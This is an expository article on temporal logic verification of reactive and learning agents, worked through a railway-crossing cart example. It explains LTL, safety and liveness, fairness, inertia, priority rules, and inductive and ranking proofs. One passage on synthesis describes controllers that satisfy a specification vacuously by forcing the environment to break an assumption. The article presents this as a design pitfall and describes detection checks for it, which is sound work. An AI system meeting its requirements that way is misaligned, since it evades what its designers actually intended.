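# Temporal logic verification of reactive and learning agents

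## Reactive agents, their rules and the language of temporal logic

Temporal logic verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving how a system will behave throughout its run. A designer writes a requirement as a formula of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and then tries to prove, by hand or by machine, that every possible run meets it. Most of these systems are reactive. A reactive agent runs indefinitely and chooses each action based on what it currently senses and remembers. Examples include an operating system and a robot that must keep clear of people. Some reactive agents also learn. They may have to find out which rules hold in their surroundings, rewrite the rules they act on, or get their behaviour from trial-and-error training, which makes it harder to say what a proof about them covers.

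The simplest way to describe a reactive agent is as a set of rules, each of which pairs a condition, called a guard, with an action to take while the guard holds. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, work with AgentSpeak, a programming language of roughly this kind in which each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps to carry out. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), distinguish an agent's use of a formal language to reason from a designer's use of it to specify and verify what the agent does. Verification needs only the designer's use, so the agent can be a short table of rules that does no logical reasoning and has no representation of the future.

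### Programs that are not meant to stop

Early work on program correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute something and halt. Proving such a program correct means proving that its output is right if it halts, and that it does halt. These criteria don't suit an operating system, which has no final output and should not halt.

The Israeli computer scientist Amir Pnueli started from this gap in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), the paper that brought temporal logic into the field. He proposed judging such a program by how events in its run depend on one another in time. An operating system is correct, for instance, if every request is eventually followed by a grant. He reduced correctness to two notions, invariance (a condition holds throughout the run) and eventuality (whenever p happens, q happens then or later). The older notions are special cases of these. "If the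 program is at its exit, the output is right" is an invariant, and "a program with a proper input reaches its exit with the right output" is an eventuality.

Leslie Lamport arrived at much the same division in the same year, for programs with several processes running at once. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the names "safety" and "liveness" for the two classes. By his own account, Lamport took the words from Petri nets, an older notation for concurrent systems.

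The operators came from tense logic, which Arthur Prior invented to address old philosophical puzzles about determinism, divine foreknowledge and human freedom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* recounts. Pnueli and Nissim Francez had earlier tried putting an explicit clock variable into their formulas, which let them express any dependence on time. Pnueli came to think this was too expressive because it obscured which facts about time a proof used. He took only a small fragment of the philosophers' work, keeping two operators, F for "eventually" and G for "always". He left aside exact timing, such as whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds, which requires time-bounded operators.

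Pnueli asked whether a logic of time is needed at all, and conceded that invariants do not need one. Neither does a deterministic program with a single thread of control, because its current line and the values of its loop counters determine how far the run has got. This no longer holds when a program runs in a cycle, since being at a given line does not show whether this is the first visit or the thousandth, or when several processes interleave. In those cases the program's location does not determine the time, so a proof that something eventually happens needs a way to refer to time.

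Harel and Vardi (2012) recall in *Amir Pnueli* that program verification was widely thought hopeless when the 1977 paper revived it. Pnueli received the Turing Award for the work in 1996. The term "reactive system", which he and David Harel coined in 1986, is newer than the logic.

### States, traces and a railway crossing

Pnueli modelled a system as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a relation that determines which states can follow which, and an initial state. A state gives the value of every relevant variable at one moment. A run starts in the initial state and follows the relation one step at a time, producing an infinite sequence of states called a trace. If a run stops, the convention is to repeat its last state forever. The model is not specific to software. Pnueli mentioned programs that drive robots, and even biological systems, provided that they change in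 discrete steps.

The following example is an invented illustration, kept as small as possible. A cart has to get over a railway crossing. At each step it is in one of four positions: *waiting* in front of the rails, on the *first* half of the crossing, on the *second* half, or *across*. Beside the rails stands a lamp, green or red. A green lamp at step t means that no train will be on the crossing at steps t+1 and t+2. The cart follows these rules:

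- if it is waiting and the lamp is green, enter;
- if it is on the crossing, continue;
- otherwise, wait.

Entering takes the cart to the first half at the next step, continuing moves it on by one position, and waiting leaves it where it is, so a cart that has got across stays across. A run starts with the cart waiting, the lamp red and no train. Here is one possible trace:

| Step | Cart | Lamp | Train on crossing |
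|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | waiting | red | no |
| 1 | waiting | red | yes |
| 2 | waiting | green | no |
| 3 | first | red | no |
| 4 | second | red | no |
| 5 | across | red | yes |
| 6, 7, … | across | red | no |

To turn this into a transition system, we need to add a variable to the state that records whether the lamp was green at the previous step. The transition relation can depend only on the current state, but a green lamp restricts trains two steps ahead. At step 3 above, for example, the lamp is already red, but still no train may come at step 4. With four positions and three yes-or-no variables, there are at most 32 states.

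The cart's rules determine what it does, but the lamp and the trains can behave in many ways, so one agent can have many traces. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, calls a program correct only if *every* possible execution has the required property. He grants that this seems unreasonably strong, and that he would be content with a program that worked 99.99% of the time. Testing can achieve that for many programs but mostly not for concurrent ones, because tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible orderings of events, and a small change in the hardware can bring out failures in a program that has run correctly for years.

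### The five operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single traces. Its formulas combine plain conditions on a state, such as *waiting* or *green*, using the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and five temporal operators. Pnueli used two of these operators, G and F. The others are X ("at the next step"), U ("until") and W ("until, or forever"). "Until" goes back to Hans Kamp's 1968 work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to define "eventually" from it.

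A formula is true or false at a particular step of a trace. Let φ and ψ be any formulas, and let i be a step.

- A plain condition holds at step i if it is true in the state at step i.
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i+1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k.
- F φ is short for *true* U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ.
- φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

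A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. In the table below, only the cart's position matters, and the dots mean that the last position repeats forever.

| Formula | Reading | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G waiting | the cart is waiting now and at every later step | waiting, waiting, … | waiting, first, second, across, … |
| F across | the cart is across now or at some later step | waiting, first, second, across, … | waiting, waiting, … |
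| X first | the cart is on the first half at the next step | waiting, first, second, across, … | waiting, waiting, first, second, across, … |
| waiting U first | the cart reaches the first half, and waits at every step before that | waiting, waiting, first, second, across, … | waiting, waiting, … |
| waiting W first | the same, except that the cart may also wait forever | waiting, waiting, … | waiting, second, across, … |

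In the last trace in the table, the cart jumps straight to the second half, which a cart that follows the rules could not do. This still counts as a trace because a trace can be any sequence of states, and a formula has a truth value on every trace.

The choice between U and W can decide who is to blame for a failure. If *on* stands for "first or second", that is, on the crossing, then ¬on W green requires the cart to keep off the rails until the lamp first turns green. The formula ¬on U green also requires the lamp to turn green at some point, which the cart cannot bring about.

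F also requires care. Pnueli counted the present as part of the future, and LTL has kept this convention, so F green is already true if the lamp is green now. A designer who means "green at some later step" has to write X F green. Such mistakes are common even among people who use the logic professionally. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports four rounds of surveys over two years with students of an applied logic course and 29 researchers, all of whom had met LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. They made errors in all three tasks, most often when translating English into LTL, which is what writing a specification requires. Two of the investigators had begun the project after a research talk in which a roboticist's introduction to LTL contained a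 mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. No tool protects against such mistakes, since a checker checks the formula it is given, even if that formula is not what the designer meant.

Some researchers also want to leave X out of the language. Lamport counts a condition as a property only if its truth does not change when a state repeats a few more times, and X first fails that test, as its row in the table shows. We keep X here because the meaning of the lamp at the crossing depends on counting steps.

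### Safety, liveness and fairness

Two requirements on the cart will do for most purposes:

- no collision: G ¬(on ∧ train)
- arrival: G (waiting → F across)

If the cart's only rule is "wait", it waits at every step of every trace. It is never on the crossing, so ¬(on ∧ train) holds at each step whatever the trains do, and the no-collision requirement is met. The arrival requirement fails at step 0, because *waiting* is true there and *across* never becomes true. Lamport's 2024 tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* gives the classic parallel. Mutual exclusion requires that two processes never be in their critical sections (the stretches of code that only one may execute at a time) together, and an algorithm in which no process ever enters one meets this requirement trivially. Lamport states the general point in his book: "A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties." This matters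 in practice because a mistake in the model can remove, unnoticed, the behaviour that would have caused a violation, and then every safety check passes. One way to catch such a mistake is to check that something good can still happen.

No collision is a safety property: something bad never happens. Arrival is a liveness property: something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned these slogans into definitions. A property is a set of traces, and

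- it is a *safety* property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair the damage;
- it is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning, of any trace whatever, has some continuation that satisfies it.

A collision at step 7 remains a collision however the trace continues. But a cart that has waited for a million steps could still get across, so no finite prefix of a trace violates arrival. Here a continuation can be any sequence of states, even one that the agent's rules don't allow. If the cart's only rule is "wait", it will never arrive, but nobody can infer this from watching the cart without knowing the rule.

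Many requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula *waiting* U *first*, for example, combines the safety property *waiting* W *first* with the liveness property F *first*. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every trace except those that are in S but not in P. The traces in both S and L are then exactly those in P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then lie in S but outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S. The split matters because the two parts need different proofs, by induction for safety and by a ranking argument for liveness.

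A common complaint about liveness is that "eventually" might mean in a billion years. Lamport accepts this and notes that "within a billion years" is, strictly, a safety property, because a finite stretch of the trace would show the violation. He defends liveness as a compromise because proving a definite deadline is usually much harder. Working out why something must happen also tends to show roughly how long it takes, and a program that never finishes will miss any deadline.

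The cart with the proper rules is safe as long as the lamp keeps its meaning, since it enters only on green and needs exactly two steps to clear the rails. But it does not arrive on every trace. If the lamp stays red forever, the cart waits forever, and no rule of its own can help. Arrival needs an assumption about the lamp such as G F green, which holds when the lamp is green infinitely often, meaning that every step is followed by a later green step.

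Fairness conditions are similar, though they usually concern steps that an agent or process could take but might put off. They arose because many processes had to share one processor. Lamport reports that some people wanted "fair" to guarantee each process a proper share of processor time, but the accepted meaning became the weaker one that no process starves. Two versions are standard. Let *possible* mean that the step could happen now, and *taken* mean that it does happen now.

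- weak fairness: F G possible → G F taken
- strong fairness: G F possible → G F taken

Weak fairness requires a step to happen if it stays possible from some point on, while strong fairness requires it even if the step only becomes possible again and again. Both are liveness properties. For example, suppose a green lamp permits the cart to enter but does not force it to, and the lamp alternates between green and red forever. A cart that waits through every green phase satisfies weak fairness, because entering never stays possible for two steps in a row. Strong fairness rules out this trace. Lamport shows the same difference with a semaphore, a shared variable that lets one process at a time into its critical section. With only weak fairness, his checking program finds a run in which one process stays stuck at the entrance forever while others keep going in and out. With strong fairness for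 the entering step, this starvation disappears. The original cart needs neither condition because its rule makes it enter at the first green light.

### Proof, search and observation

Deductive proof and model checking are two of the main ways to find out whether an agent satisfies a formula. Deductive proof derives the formula from a description of the agent and its environment, using logical steps that a person or a program can check. Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a finite model for a violation. Pnueli proved in 1977 that it is always decidable whether a finite system satisfies a formula, but real programs are often too large to search completely. Lamport describes engineers checking a few very small instances and then using their judgement about the rest.

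Monitoring uses a program that reads a trace as it unfolds and reports whether the formula is satisfied, violated or still undecided. The program needs no model of the agent, but the verdicts it can reach depend heavily on the formula. At the crossing, a monitor for G ¬(on ∧ train) can report a collision at the step where it happens. A monitor for G (waiting → F across) built without the cart's rules will report "undecided" at every step of every trace, because after any step the cart could still get across, or could go back to waiting and stay there.

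## Writing the agent and its environment as formulas

To prove anything about the cart at the crossing, we need its rules and the lamp's meaning in the same language as the requirements. Merging each rule with its effect on the cart's position gives five formulas:

- G (waiting ∧ green → X first)
- G (first → X second)
- G (second → X across)
- G (waiting ∧ ¬green → X waiting)
- G (across → X across)

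Another formula requires the cart to be in exactly one position at each step. The initial condition is waiting ∧ ¬green ∧ ¬train, and the lamp's meaning is written as G (green → X ¬train ∧ X X ¬train). A proof has to cover every trace that satisfies all these formulas.

The translation can be too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, it allows traces that the real cart could never produce, so a true requirement may have no proof. A translation that is too strong is more dangerous because it excludes traces that the real cart can produce, perhaps including a collision.

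### What stays unchanged

The last two formulas in the list are needed, even though they only keep the cart where it is. Suppose the designer leaves out G (waiting ∧ ¬green → X waiting). The remaining formulas then allow a trace in which the cart waits at a red lamp at step 0 and is on the first half at step 1, together with a train. The no-collision requirement can no longer be proved, although the real cart is as safe as before. A check that the cart *can* get across would still pass, but perhaps only because the formulas now allow it to jump there.

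The missing condition is inertia, meaning that a fact stays as it is unless something changes it. In a programming language, a variable keeps its value until a statement assigns a new one, but logic has no such built-in rule. *Specifying Steps in TLA+*, a page about Lamport's specification language TLA+, reports that almost all programmers and software engineers expect deleting such a condition to make no difference. The page gives an example from ordinary speech, which doesn't assume inertia either. If I tell you that John and I ate at a trattoria and that I then went home, you don't conclude that John spent the night there.

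In artificial intelligence this is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. An object's colour doesn't change when someone opens a door, goes for a walk or elects a new prime minister of Canada, to take the examples in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, and a naive description needs a separate formula for each of these non-effects. A successor state axiom, the form that *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) uses, avoids this with one formula per fact. In LTL it looks like this:

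G (X f ↔ made-true ∨ (f ∧ ¬made-false))

A fact f holds at the next step if and only if something makes it true now, or it already holds and nothing makes it false. For the cart's waiting position, the axiom is G (X waiting ↔ waiting ∧ ¬green), because nothing brings the cart back and only a green lamp makes it leave. With ten actions and twenty facts, twenty such axioms replace up to two hundred formulas stating which facts each action leaves unchanged.

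TLA+ takes the plainer approach of listing the variables that each step leaves unchanged. Dropping these lists, as newcomers regularly propose, would shorten most real specifications by less than 5%, according to *The Specification Language TLA* (2016). It also says that the redundancy lets a model checker catch the common error of forgetting to give a variable its new value.

Inertia should not apply to everything, though. The lamp and the trains have no inertia formulas, so they can change while the cart waits. Lamport (2018), in *Stuttering Steps*, defends this as the normal reading of mathematics. The equation x + y = 1 does not constrain z, and a description of a clock that shows hours and minutes should not rule out a seconds display elsewhere that changes between minutes. A description in which the world stands still whenever the agent does nothing would be too strong for the crossing,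 where the cart waits because a train may go by.

### When two guards hold at once

Suppose that in the invented example a keeper at the crossing can also raise a flag, and the cart gets the extra rule "if waiting and the flag is up, wait". The obvious translation is G (waiting ∧ flag → X waiting). But if the lamp is green while the flag is up, the formulas require a waiting cart to be both on the first half and still waiting at the next step. No trace can satisfy both requirements, so the formulas exclude every trace in which the lamp is green and the flag is up while the cart is waiting. Proofs from these formulas therefore don't cover the case for which the designer added the flag.

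A priority order removes the clash. If the flag outranks the lamp, the entering formula becomes G (waiting ∧ green ∧ ¬flag → X first), and the flag's formula does not change. The designer can instead leave the choice open by restricting both formulas to cases where only one guard holds and adding G (waiting ∧ green ∧ flag → X (waiting ∨ first)). Any proof then has to work for both moves. This takes more effort, but the proof also covers a cart whose builder has not yet chosen between them. A larger rule set may need a general procedure for resolving conflicts, since nobody will foresee every pair of rules that can clash.

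### TEAL: rules in a world that moves by itself

Gabbay, Nossum and Thielscher (1997), in *Agents in proactive environments*, designed TEAL (Temporal Executable Action Language) for worlds that change whether or not an agent acts. A bank account earns interest between its owner's deposits, for instance. TEAL divides facts into inert ones, such as whether a light is on, and transient ones, such as the sound of a doorbell, which last a single step. Actions are transient. A rule has the form

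conditions ∧ exec(a) → future facts

where exec(a) means that someone carries out action a now. The conditions may look back to earlier steps, and the effects may lie several steps ahead.

In the main example of Gabbay and colleagues, users u1 and u2 share a computer and each needs two resources, r1 and r2, at the same time. The operating system may also reserve either resource, on a schedule that nobody has written down. Let *free r1* mean that neither user has r1 and the system doesn't have it either. The rules for u1, in the notation used so far, include

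- G (free r1 ∧ exec(u1 takes r1) → X (u1 has r1))
- G (u1 has r1 ∧ u1 has r2 ∧ exec(u1 succeeds) → X (¬(u1 has r1) ∧ ¬(u1 has r2)))

r2 and u2 have matching rules, and constraints give each resource at most one holder. In the run below, both users succeed even though the system takes r2 for maintenance partway through. The columns for r1 and r2 show who holds the resource before each step's action takes effect.

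| Step | Action | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1 takes r1 | free | free |
| 2 | u1 takes r2 | u1 | free |
| 3 | u1 succeeds | u1 | u1 |
| 4 | u2 takes r1, system takes r2 | free | free |
| 5–11 | none | u2 | system |
| 12 | system drops r2 | u2 | system |
| 13 | u2 takes r2 | u2 | free |
| 14 | u2 succeeds | u2 | u2 |

By inertia, u2 holds r1 from step 5 on, so no rule has to state this. The users' own rules don't make the system drop r2 at step 12, so u2's success depends on what the environment does.

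Other runs end badly. If u1 gets r1 and u2 gets r2, each needs what the other has. Under the rules above, a user can release a resource only by succeeding, so neither ever will. Gabbay and colleagues remark that "livelock" is the more proper word, since the operating system carries on, but they keep the name "deadlock" and add a constraint against it:

(u1 has r1 → ¬(u2 has r2)) ∧ (u1 has r2 → ¬(u2 has r1))

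Suppose u1 has r1 and u2 tries to take r2. The resource is free, so the rule's guard holds. If the rule were applied, u2 would have r2 at the next step, and u1 would still have r1 by inertia. This would violate the constraint, so TEAL blocks the rule. User u2 gets no resource, and u1 can take r2, finish the job and release both. If both users try to take their resources at the same time, neither rule violates the constraint alone but the two together do, so something must block one of them.

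In TEAL, the constraint is an instruction to the interpreter that runs the rules. When a verifier adds the same formula to a description of an existing computer, it only removes the deadlocked traces from the description. This is legitimate only if the computer has a component that refuses the second request. Otherwise, the proof of "no deadlock" assumes what it is supposed to prove. The constraint also does not guarantee success, because the system could still take r2 and never release it.

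When rules clash and no constraint settles the matter, the more specific rule takes precedence in TEAL's semantics. For example, lifting a table on the left or the right alone spills a glass of water, but lifting both sides together does not. The rule for both sides has all the conditions of each one-sided rule and more, so it overrides them. If one agent pushes a door open while another pulls it shut, neither rule is more specific. Many earlier formalisms treated such a state as inconsistent and allowed no conclusions from it. Gabbay and colleagues leave only the disputed fact undecided. The door may end up open or closed, but if a third agent lifts one side of the table at the same moment, the water still spills. In the cart's case, leaving the disputed fact undecided amounts to the free choice between waiting and entering.

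TEAL belongs to a family of executable temporal logics, in which the formulas are themselves the program. The family includes MetateM and its multi-agent version, Concurrent MetateM. Fisher's *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework* describes how an interpreter runs the formulas by building a trace that satisfies them, one state at a time. The interpreter collects what the rules require of the next state, adds as many outstanding "eventually" goals as fit, starting with the oldest, and picks a state that satisfies them all. If it gets stuck in a loop with goals still open, it backtracks to an earlier choice. This closes the gap between specification and program, at least for an agent that can still revise its choices, unlike a cart that has already driven onto the rails. MetateM also gives the agent and the environment separate facts to control, whereas TEAL assumes they will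 interfere with the same ones.

### Teleo-reactive programs: the first believed guard wins

The most developed use of a priority order comes from robotics. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, proposed programs that consist of an ordered list of rules. The robot scans the list from the top and carries out the action of the first rule whose guard holds. Actions can be durative: *move* keeps the robot moving for as long as its rule stays the first that applies, and stops when another rule takes over. The programmer works backwards from the goal, which is the guard of the first rule. The cart's program could look like this:

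- across → do nothing
- on → continue
- green → enter
- true → wait

Nilsson calls a program complete if at least one guard holds at all times, which the guard *true* in the last line ensures. He also requires regression, meaning that each action, if kept up while its guard is the first to hold, normally brings about a guard higher in the list. A program with both properties reaches its goal if there are no errors in sensing or execution. In the cart program, "normally" includes an assumption about the environment. Continuing gets the cart across and entering gets it onto the crossing, but waiting does not turn the lamp green, so the last rule satisfies regression only if the environment turns it green.

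TeleoR is a later language of this kind, in which rules can have variables and call other procedures. Its guards are queries to a belief store, a database that the robot's sensors keep updating. Clark, Dongol and Robinson (2019), in *Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs*, give the meaning of a procedure call C as a single LTL formula. With K₁, K₂, … for the guards and A₁, A₂, … for the actions, it is

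G ∀i, θ [ do C ∧ bel Kᵢθ ∧ (∀j < i: ¬∃θ′ bel Kⱼθ′) → do Aᵢθ ]

The parts work as follows.

- *do C* is true while the call C is running, so the formula puts no demands on a procedure that nobody has called.
- θ is a way of filling in a rule's variables, for example with "left" for the direction in which the robot sees a bottle. *bel Kᵢθ* means that the i-th guard, filled in this way, follows from the belief store.
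- The bracket with j < i is the priority order. No earlier guard may follow from the belief store, however one fills in its variables.
- *do Aᵢθ* is the action, with the same values that satisfied the guard.
- The G in front makes all this hold at every step, so the robot drops an action as soon as its beliefs favour another rule.

When a procedure calls another, one applies the formula again at the lower level. Clark and colleagues use the example of a robot that looks for bottles. If the robot's only belief is that there is a bottle far off to the left, its top procedure calls an approach procedure, whose own rules make the robot move forward at speed 4.5 while turning left at 0.5.

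This formula has no X because the action starts in the same state as the belief that triggers it. The action's effects on the world need separate formulas. The formula is also a one-way implication. It requires the robot to turn when the turning rule fires, but by itself it doesn't stop the robot from moving forward at the same time. Clark and colleagues state in words that no action runs unless a rule has fired it, and their proof relies on this. A machine-checked version would have to include this condition as another formula, much like an inertia condition.

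### Beliefs, facts and the assumptions between them

The cart formulas at the start of this section use *green* both for the lamp's actual state and for what the cart acts on, which assumes a perfect sensor. If low sun makes a red lamp look green, the real cart enters, but the formulas allow no trace in which it enters on red. The fix is to use a separate variable, *bel green*, in the guard and add an explicit assumption linking it to the lamp.

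The cart's two requirements need different assumptions linking belief to fact. Avoiding collisions requires G (bel green → green), meaning the cart never believes the light is green when it isn't. A cart that sometimes misses a green light is still safe. To arrive, however, the cart must not keep missing green lights. For this, it is enough to assume G (green → bel green) and that the lamp is green infinitely often. With one variable for both belief and fact, neither linking assumption would appear, so nobody could check whether the sensor meets it.

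Even an agent with a flawless sensor can be wrong about its environment, because the sensor doesn't see everything. In *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, Saribatur and Eiter give the example of a robot searching for a missing person on a three-by-three grid with obstacles. The robot sees only along its row and column, and its policy is to go to the farthest point in view. Three of their grids look the same from the starting corner, so the robot makes the same first move in each. In one grid it finds the person, in another it moves back and forth between two corners forever, and in the third it may do either. A proof about this robot has to cover every environment consistent with what it has seen.

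Clark and colleagues divide assumptions about the environment into three kinds, according to where each applies on the path from the program to the world and back.

| Kind | What it links | Example for the bottle robot |
|---|---|---|
| Action | a command to its physical effect | if the robot executes "turn right at x", its rotation speed is x |
| Physics | one physical fact to others | if it keeps rotating on the spot until a bottle is in front of it, a bottle will eventually be in front of it |
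| Sensor | a physical fact to a belief | if a bottle is in front of it, it believes that it sees one |

Each state in their traces therefore has three parts: the environment the robot senses, the resulting belief store, and the environment after the robot has acted. To link each state to the next, they also need to assume that nothing outside the robot changes its speed in between. From all this, they prove by hand that turning on the spot eventually brings a bottle into view.

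The split shows which expert to ask about each assumption, and it lets a designer loosen one without changing the others. If the wheels slip, for example, the action assumption can allow a rotation speed within 10% of x. The assumptions can still be false, though. The physics assumption holds for an empty table only if someone eventually puts a bottle on it. Clark and colleagues also describe a case in which someone moves the bottle away every time the robot gets close, so the robot never succeeds and chases the bottle until its battery runs out.

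### Assumptions that no world can satisfy

Once the assumptions are explicit, the claim to prove has the form "assumptions → requirement". An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so if no trace satisfies the assumptions, the claim holds for any requirement and for its negation.

Such contradictions may not be obvious. Suppose the designer of the crossing assumes G (train ∨ X train), meaning that a train is on the crossing at least every other step. To make sure the cart arrives, the designer also assumes G F green. Each assumption is plausible and can hold without the other. But a green lamp at step t rules out a train at both t+1 and t+2, while the first assumption requires one at t+1 or t+2, so no trace satisfies both assumptions and the lamp's meaning. One can then "prove" that a cart that ignores the lamp and drives onto the rails will never collide with a train. It helps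 to use a tool to find a trace that satisfies all the assumptions before proving anything from them.

A formula can also pass vacuously when the assumptions are consistent. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition of this problem to Beatty and Bryant in 1994. By that definition, "always, if p then q" suffers from antecedent failure in a model where p never happens. If a modelling mistake keeps the lamp red forever, then "whenever the lamp is green, the cart enters" passes whatever the cart does. Checks for this kind of vacuity are now a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

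An assumption that some traces satisfy but the agent can break is harder to spot. This matters most in synthesis, where a program constructs the agent from its specification and may produce one that meets the specification only by breaking the assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives the example of the requirement *out* U *in*, where the agent controls *out* and the environment controls *in*. No agent can guarantee this requirement, since *in* may never become true. If we assume F *in*, the agent can meet it as intended, by keeping *out* true until *in* becomes true. Assuming F *out* also makes the problem solvable, but only because the agent can keep *out* false forever, which breaks the assumption and frees the agent from the requirement.

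*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment assumption as a formula for which the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. G F green qualifies because the lamp can always turn green again, but F ¬waiting does not, because the cart can stay put. In the worst case, the time needed to decide whether an LTL formula qualifies grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

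Even an assumption that passes may be stronger than necessary. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a hardware specification in which every request must eventually get a grant, but a *cancel* signal forbids a grant at the next step. An environment that cancels at every step makes this impossible. The assumption G ¬cancel solves the problem, but an agent built on it can ignore the cancel signal. It is enough to assume that each request is followed by a later step without a cancel, G (request → X F ¬cancel), and the agent must then still obey the signal.

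These faults still occur in current robotics. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, synthesize controllers for robots, including a quadcopter, whose actions may fail and need retrying. They test for breakable assumptions by replacing the robot's goal with an impossible one and lifting its other obligations. If the robot can still "win", it can only do so by forcing the environment to break an assumption. They also found that with one way of writing the fairness condition for retries, synthesis could return a controller that met its specification but entered cycles from which it could never reach the goal. Their software therefore checks each finished controller for such cycles and does not deploy one that has them.

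## Proving a property by hand

The cart at the crossing has infinitely many possible traces, so one proves its properties by looking at single steps. To prove that something always holds, one shows that no step can break it. To prove that something eventually happens, one shows that the steps keep bringing it closer and cannot stall forever.

### Induction for "always"

In 1977 Pnueli could already point to a widely accepted method for proving invariance, called inductive assertions. To prove G P, where P is a condition on states:

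1. Show that P holds in the initial state.
2. Show that every possible step from a state where P holds leads to a state where P holds.

If P holds in every initial state, and every transition from a state where P holds leads to another such state, then P holds at every step of every trace. A condition that passes both tests is an inductive invariant. The second test covers all states in which P holds, even those that no run can reach. This avoids having to work out which states are reachable, but the proof can fail even when P holds on every run.

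It fails for the cart's no-collision requirement. Let P be ¬(on ∧ train). The cart starts in front of the rails, so P holds initially. But the description of the crossing also allows this step:

| | Cart | Lamp | Lamp one step earlier | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | first | red | red | no |
| After | second | red | red | yes |

P holds before the step, since there is no train. The lamp was not green at either of the last two steps, so nothing keeps a train away, and there is a collision after the step. The state before the step is usually called a counterexample to induction. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIll* that if P is true on every run, all such states must be unreachable, because a run that reached one could go on to violate P. This one is unreachable because the cart gets onto the first half only if the lamp was green one step earlier. P doesn't include this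 fact, so the proof cannot use it.

The remedy is to prove something stronger. Let c be the number of promised train-free steps that remain. It is 2 whenever the lamp is green. At a red step it is one less than at the step before, but never below 0, and it starts at 0. The lamp's promise then becomes "if c ≥ 1, there is no train at the next step". The counter only records what the lamp has done, so adding it excludes no behaviour of the real crossing. The stronger condition, Q, is

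¬(on ∧ train) ∧ (first → c ≥ 1)

Q implies P, so it is enough to prove G Q. Q holds at the start because the cart is waiting. That leaves the steps:

| Now | Cart next | Why Q holds next |
|---|---|---|
| waiting, lamp red | waiting | the cart is off the crossing |
| waiting, lamp green | first | c is 2, so no train comes next, and c will still be at least 1 |
| first | second | Q says that c ≥ 1, so no train comes next |
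| second | across | the cart is off the crossing |
| across | across | the cart is off the crossing |

The third row is the step that failed before. It now goes through because Q carries the missing fact along.

If a property is false, strengthening it will not make it provable. Suppose the crossing were three positions long and the lamp still guaranteed only two train-free steps. If the lamp flashed green once, the cart would enter, and a train could arrive while the cart was in the third position. This counterexample is reachable, so the fault is in the crossing rather than the proof.

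Sometimes one can look further back instead of strengthening P. In k-induction, one shows that P holds in the first k states of every run, and that whenever it has held for k states in a row, it holds in the next. With k = 2, the crossing needs no counter. A cart on the first half must have been waiting at a green lamp one step earlier, so the bad "before" state in the table has no possible predecessor and the case never arises.

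Finding the right strengthening takes insight into why the system works. Su and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds three numbers in two different orders, using two pairs of intermediate registers, and should always get the same result. "The two results are equal" is not inductive, because it allows the two pairs to have different sums. Adding the condition that the sums are equal makes it inductive. A person sees this quickly, but a standard algorithm that builds invariants out of single bits needs a number of clauses that grows exponentially with the width of the registers. Su and colleagues therefore have a language model read the circuit and the counterexample and suggest a helper condition. The condition must also pass a checker, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof. They used this method to prove that two processor cores, NERV and PicoRV32,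 comply with the RISC-V instruction set, with stand-in definitions for the multiplication and division instructions.

### A decreasing quantity for "eventually"

Proofs of liveness use a ranking function, which assigns each state a value that measures its distance to the goal. The values come from a set in which no sequence can decrease forever, such as the natural numbers.

Lotan and Shoham (2024), in *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic*, give a rule that suits the crossing. It proves claims of the form G F r → F q, meaning that if r is true infinitely often, q eventually becomes true. One has to find a condition φ and a ranking function f, and then show four things:

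1. φ holds initially, unless q already does.
2. Every step from a state where φ holds either reaches q or leads to a state where φ holds.
3. No such step increases f, unless it reaches q.
4. If r holds before such a step, the step decreases f, unless it reaches q.

Suppose all four are true and q never happens. Then f never increases, and it decreases every time r holds. Since r holds infinitely often, f would have to decrease infinitely often, which is impossible.

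For the cart, r is *green* and q is *across*. Let φ be "the cart is waiting or on the crossing", and let f be the number of moves left, which is 3 when the cart is waiting, 2 on the first half of the crossing and 1 on the second. The cart starts waiting and never moves backwards, which proves the first three points. If the lamp is green, a waiting cart enters and f drops from 3 to 2. A cart on the crossing moves forward whatever the lamp shows. So the cart gets across if G F green holds.

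Under the arrival requirement, G (waiting → F across), the cart must eventually get across from every step at which it is waiting. The same argument works from any such step, because a lamp that is green infinitely often is still green infinitely often after that step. The proof also shows that the cart is across three steps after the first green lamp. Trains play no part in this proof, and the no-collision proof doesn't use G F green, so it still holds if the lamp gets stuck on red, although the arrival proof no longer does.

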